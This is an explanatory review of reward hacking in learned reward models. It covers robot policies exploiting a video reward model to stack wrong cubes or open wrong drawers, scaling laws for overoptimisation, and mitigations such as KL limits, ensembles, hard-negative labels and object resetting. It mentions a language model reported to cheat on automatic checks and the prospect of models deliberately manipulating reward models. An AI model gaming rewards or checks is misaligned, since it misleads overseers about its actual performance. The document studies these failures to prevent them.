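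With the near-red decoy, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks from one of the two positions, whichever cube was there. Luo and colleagues predicted that training would increase wrong stacks only when the decoy was in that position. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts with the decoy there, and fell from 18% to zero with the correct cube there.

They also made a less obvious prediction, that training with the near-red and blue decoys together would not increase wrong stacks. Robometer distinguished the blue decoy from the correct cube much better than it did the near-red one, and the policy chose a single position for both colours, so on balance the reward favoured the correct cube's position. Wrong stacks again fell from 18% to zero.

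These results are strong for a rule that needs only the starting policy's attempts, but they cover just two simulated tasks, one of which was also tested on a real robot. In the restricted experiments, which used two reward models, wrong-object failures clearly increased in only 11 of the 29 settings.

### When the true reward rises and then falls

In classical overoptimisation, the learned reward keeps rising while the true outcome gets worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of its comparisons between pairs of answers. They then optimised answers against a smaller model and measured the large model's score, which served as the true reward.

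They used two kinds of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. Its KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.4 for the best of 10 answers and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward followed these curves:

- best-of-n: R = d(a − bd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

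The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. In both curves, the term with a is the initial gain and the term with b is the loss that eventually overtakes it. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, for example, the best-of-n curve peaks at a true gain of 1.00 when d = 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers. The gain falls to 0.95 with 1,000 answers and 0.66 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results with up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted results with up to 60,000.

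Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. If longer answers were always better in the data, for instance, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores well after the extra length has stopped helping. Random error in the reward model isn't enough to explain the fall. If the learned score is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the true reward, half of any gain in the score is real on average, so the true reward keeps rising.

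Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat guessing. The large model's labels were correct by definition, so the experiment leaves out the errors people can make by choosing an answer that only looks right.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar pattern in methods such as DPO, which don't use a separate reward model. It fitted the reinforcement learning curve to these methods, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the rise and fall in quality. Correcting for length during training didn't eliminate overoptimisation.

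### How far the data allow a policy to go

Gao and colleagues didn't find a clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They assume that the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that a share p of the answers suits any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain in true reward is at most

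σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The part with M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data contain no information about other suitable answers, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. The best of N draws from a normal distribution is roughly σ√(2 log N) above the mean, which grows very slowly with N. If p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

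Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting K grow in proportion to log(pM). With ten times as many comparisons, K would rise by about 2.3 nats. In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter model supplied the labels, and the best true reward followed the predicted dependence on M closely. For the smallest reward model, a curve in log M fitted almost as well as one in its square root (R² of .990 and .992), so the results for that model don't establish the exact form.

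### Frozen reward models and stronger agents

A frozen reward model does not change while the policy trains on it, so the policy can keep exploiting an error once it finds one. Xu and Denil saw this with frozen models that scored images. A simulated walker held a walking pose without moving, and a robot arm that had dropped its object kept earning reward by staying out of the camera's view.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, instead kept updating the reward model with new comparisons as the policy changed. Their policies first imitated demonstrations of nine games, then trained on a reward model learned from up to 6,800 comparisons. They reported persistent reward hacking only when they stopped this feedback and kept the reward model fixed. Similarly, Christiano and colleagues got endless rallies in Pong when they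 collected comparisons only at the start. In most of Ibarz and colleagues' runs, a program chose between the clips using the game's true score, so those labels were more reliable than a person's would be.

Pan and others (2022), cited by Luo and colleagues, found that more capable agents exploit faulty rewards more effectively. Gao and colleagues add that behaviour changed abruptly in some of Pan's environments. Gao and colleagues' own results seem different at first, because policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best true reward at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between learned and true reward was nearly the same.

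But a comparison of two sizes is weak evidence, and a larger language model that starts with better answers isn't necessarily better at finding errors in a reward. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to deliberately manipulate a reward model, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could. METR's 2026 results for GPT-5.6 Sol, which often cheated on automatic checks, are a reason to take this warning seriously.

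### KL limits and ensembles

A KL limit helps most when the true reward rises and then falls during training, because the limit can stop training before the reward falls. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It didn't give a higher true reward than training without the penalty at the same KL divergence, although they caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

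Stopping training early doesn't solve the drawer problem. Halfway through training from the second starting policy, success had risen by 3.1 points and wrong-object failures by 2.0 points. By the end, the KL divergence from the starting policy had about doubled, and the increases were 8.4 and 3.8 points. Stopping halfway would have prevented some wrong-object failures but lost more than half of the gain in success. From the first starting policy, training on Robometer and on the true reward led to nearly equal KL divergences, but only Robometer greatly increased wrong-object failures, so distance from the starting policy wasn't the cause.

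An ensemble uses several reward models and can take the lowest of their scores as the reward. If three models each wrongly accept 10% of failures, all three accept 0.1% when their errors are independent, but still 10% when they make the same errors. In Xu and Denil's walking task, an ensemble did better than a single model at first, but the policy soon deteriorated because none of the models was reliable on the policy's new behaviour. On the lifting task, the ensemble did no better than the single model.

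Using the lower of Robometer's and RoboReward's scores wouldn't stop training from increasing wrong-object failures in the drawer task. RoboReward's scores averaged .95 for both successes and wrong-object failures, and must have averaged about .72 for the other failures. Robometer's average is lower for every outcome. If each attempt had its group's average score, the lower score would always be Robometer's, and the result would be the same as training on Robometer alone.

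### Fresh labels and harder examples

Fresh labels address the cause more directly, because people can judge the behaviour that training has produced. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their curve for reinforcement learning. If the policy travels a distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each round, the total gain is

k × (d/k)[a − b log(d/k)] = d(a − b log d + b log k).

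The improvement over a single round is bd log k. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, which they didn't test. The formula also can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds, since the gains would then be unlimited too. The experiments with updated reward models, including Singh and colleagues' on a real robot, are better evidence. Aouad and colleagues' limit doesn't cover labels chosen in response to earlier results.

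The labels have to mark the mistake, though. A person who checks only whether a drawer opened would approve opening the wrong one. Luo and colleagues recommend training reward models on hard negatives, failures that closely resemble success, such as the right action on another object in the scene. Liang and colleagues point out that a model that judges success can reject only the kinds of failure that its negative examples cover, unless it correctly links the instruction to the objects.

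Nobody has tested this on Robometer in the drawer task. The closest evidence comes from a small classifier that Luo and colleagues trained on 384 labelled attempts at the same task. It gave wrong-object failures an average score of .05, below the overall mean of .12. Training with this classifier as the reward raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. Multiplying its output by Robometer's score made no detectable difference. But the classifier worked on one task, and some of its labelled attempts came from policies already trained on learned rewards.

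Changing instructions at random may not produce hard enough examples. RoboReward was trained partly on videos with altered instructions, but it still scored the wrong drawer as highly as the right one.

### Checking the reward before training

The rule for which outcomes grow gives a check that costs much less than a training run:

1. Run the starting policy on a set of test conditions.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
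3. Score all the attempts with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher, on average, than the attempts they would replace.

Luo and colleagues used 120 to 512 attempts for this check, compared with 5,040 in a training run. The check's predictions were correct in all nine of their main studies, and seven of them were made before training. On videos of the real robot, Robometer gave wrong-object failures an average score of .59, compared with .10 for all attempts, so the check would have found the problem there too.

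However, someone has to know which failure to look for and which attempts it would replace. The policy must also already make the mistake sometimes. If the arm has never held the block up to the camera, no one can tell from its first few hundred attempts that the reward model would score this highly.

### Putting the other objects back

Luo and colleagues repaired the reward by using the simulator to remove the movements that had given wrong-object failures their high scores. After each attempt, the program returns every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, renders the video frames again and gives them to Robometer. If the robot wrongly opened the upper drawer, that drawer now appears unmoved. The average score for wrong-object failures fell from .61 to .19, below the new overall mean of .27, while successes still averaged .61.

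Training on this reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, about the same as training on the true reward. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had failed, wrong stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real robot, the three policies trained this way in simulation succeeded in 18.3% of trials and had wrong-object failures in 10.8%. These trials took place after the others instead of alternating with them, which slightly weakens the comparison.

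In one control, rendering the frames again without moving anything back didn't help. In another, setting the reward to zero whenever another object moved more than 1 mm reduced the drawer policy's successes from 88 to 25 out of 512. The starting policy had moved another drawer more than 1 mm in 85 of its 88 successes, so the rule removed the reward from nearly all of them.

The repair needs no outcome labels, but it needs a simulator and a list of the objects the instruction names. It also hides side effects. If the robot knocks over a glass on its way to the blue plate, the program stands the glass up again before Robometer scores the frames, so the reward can't penalise the accident.
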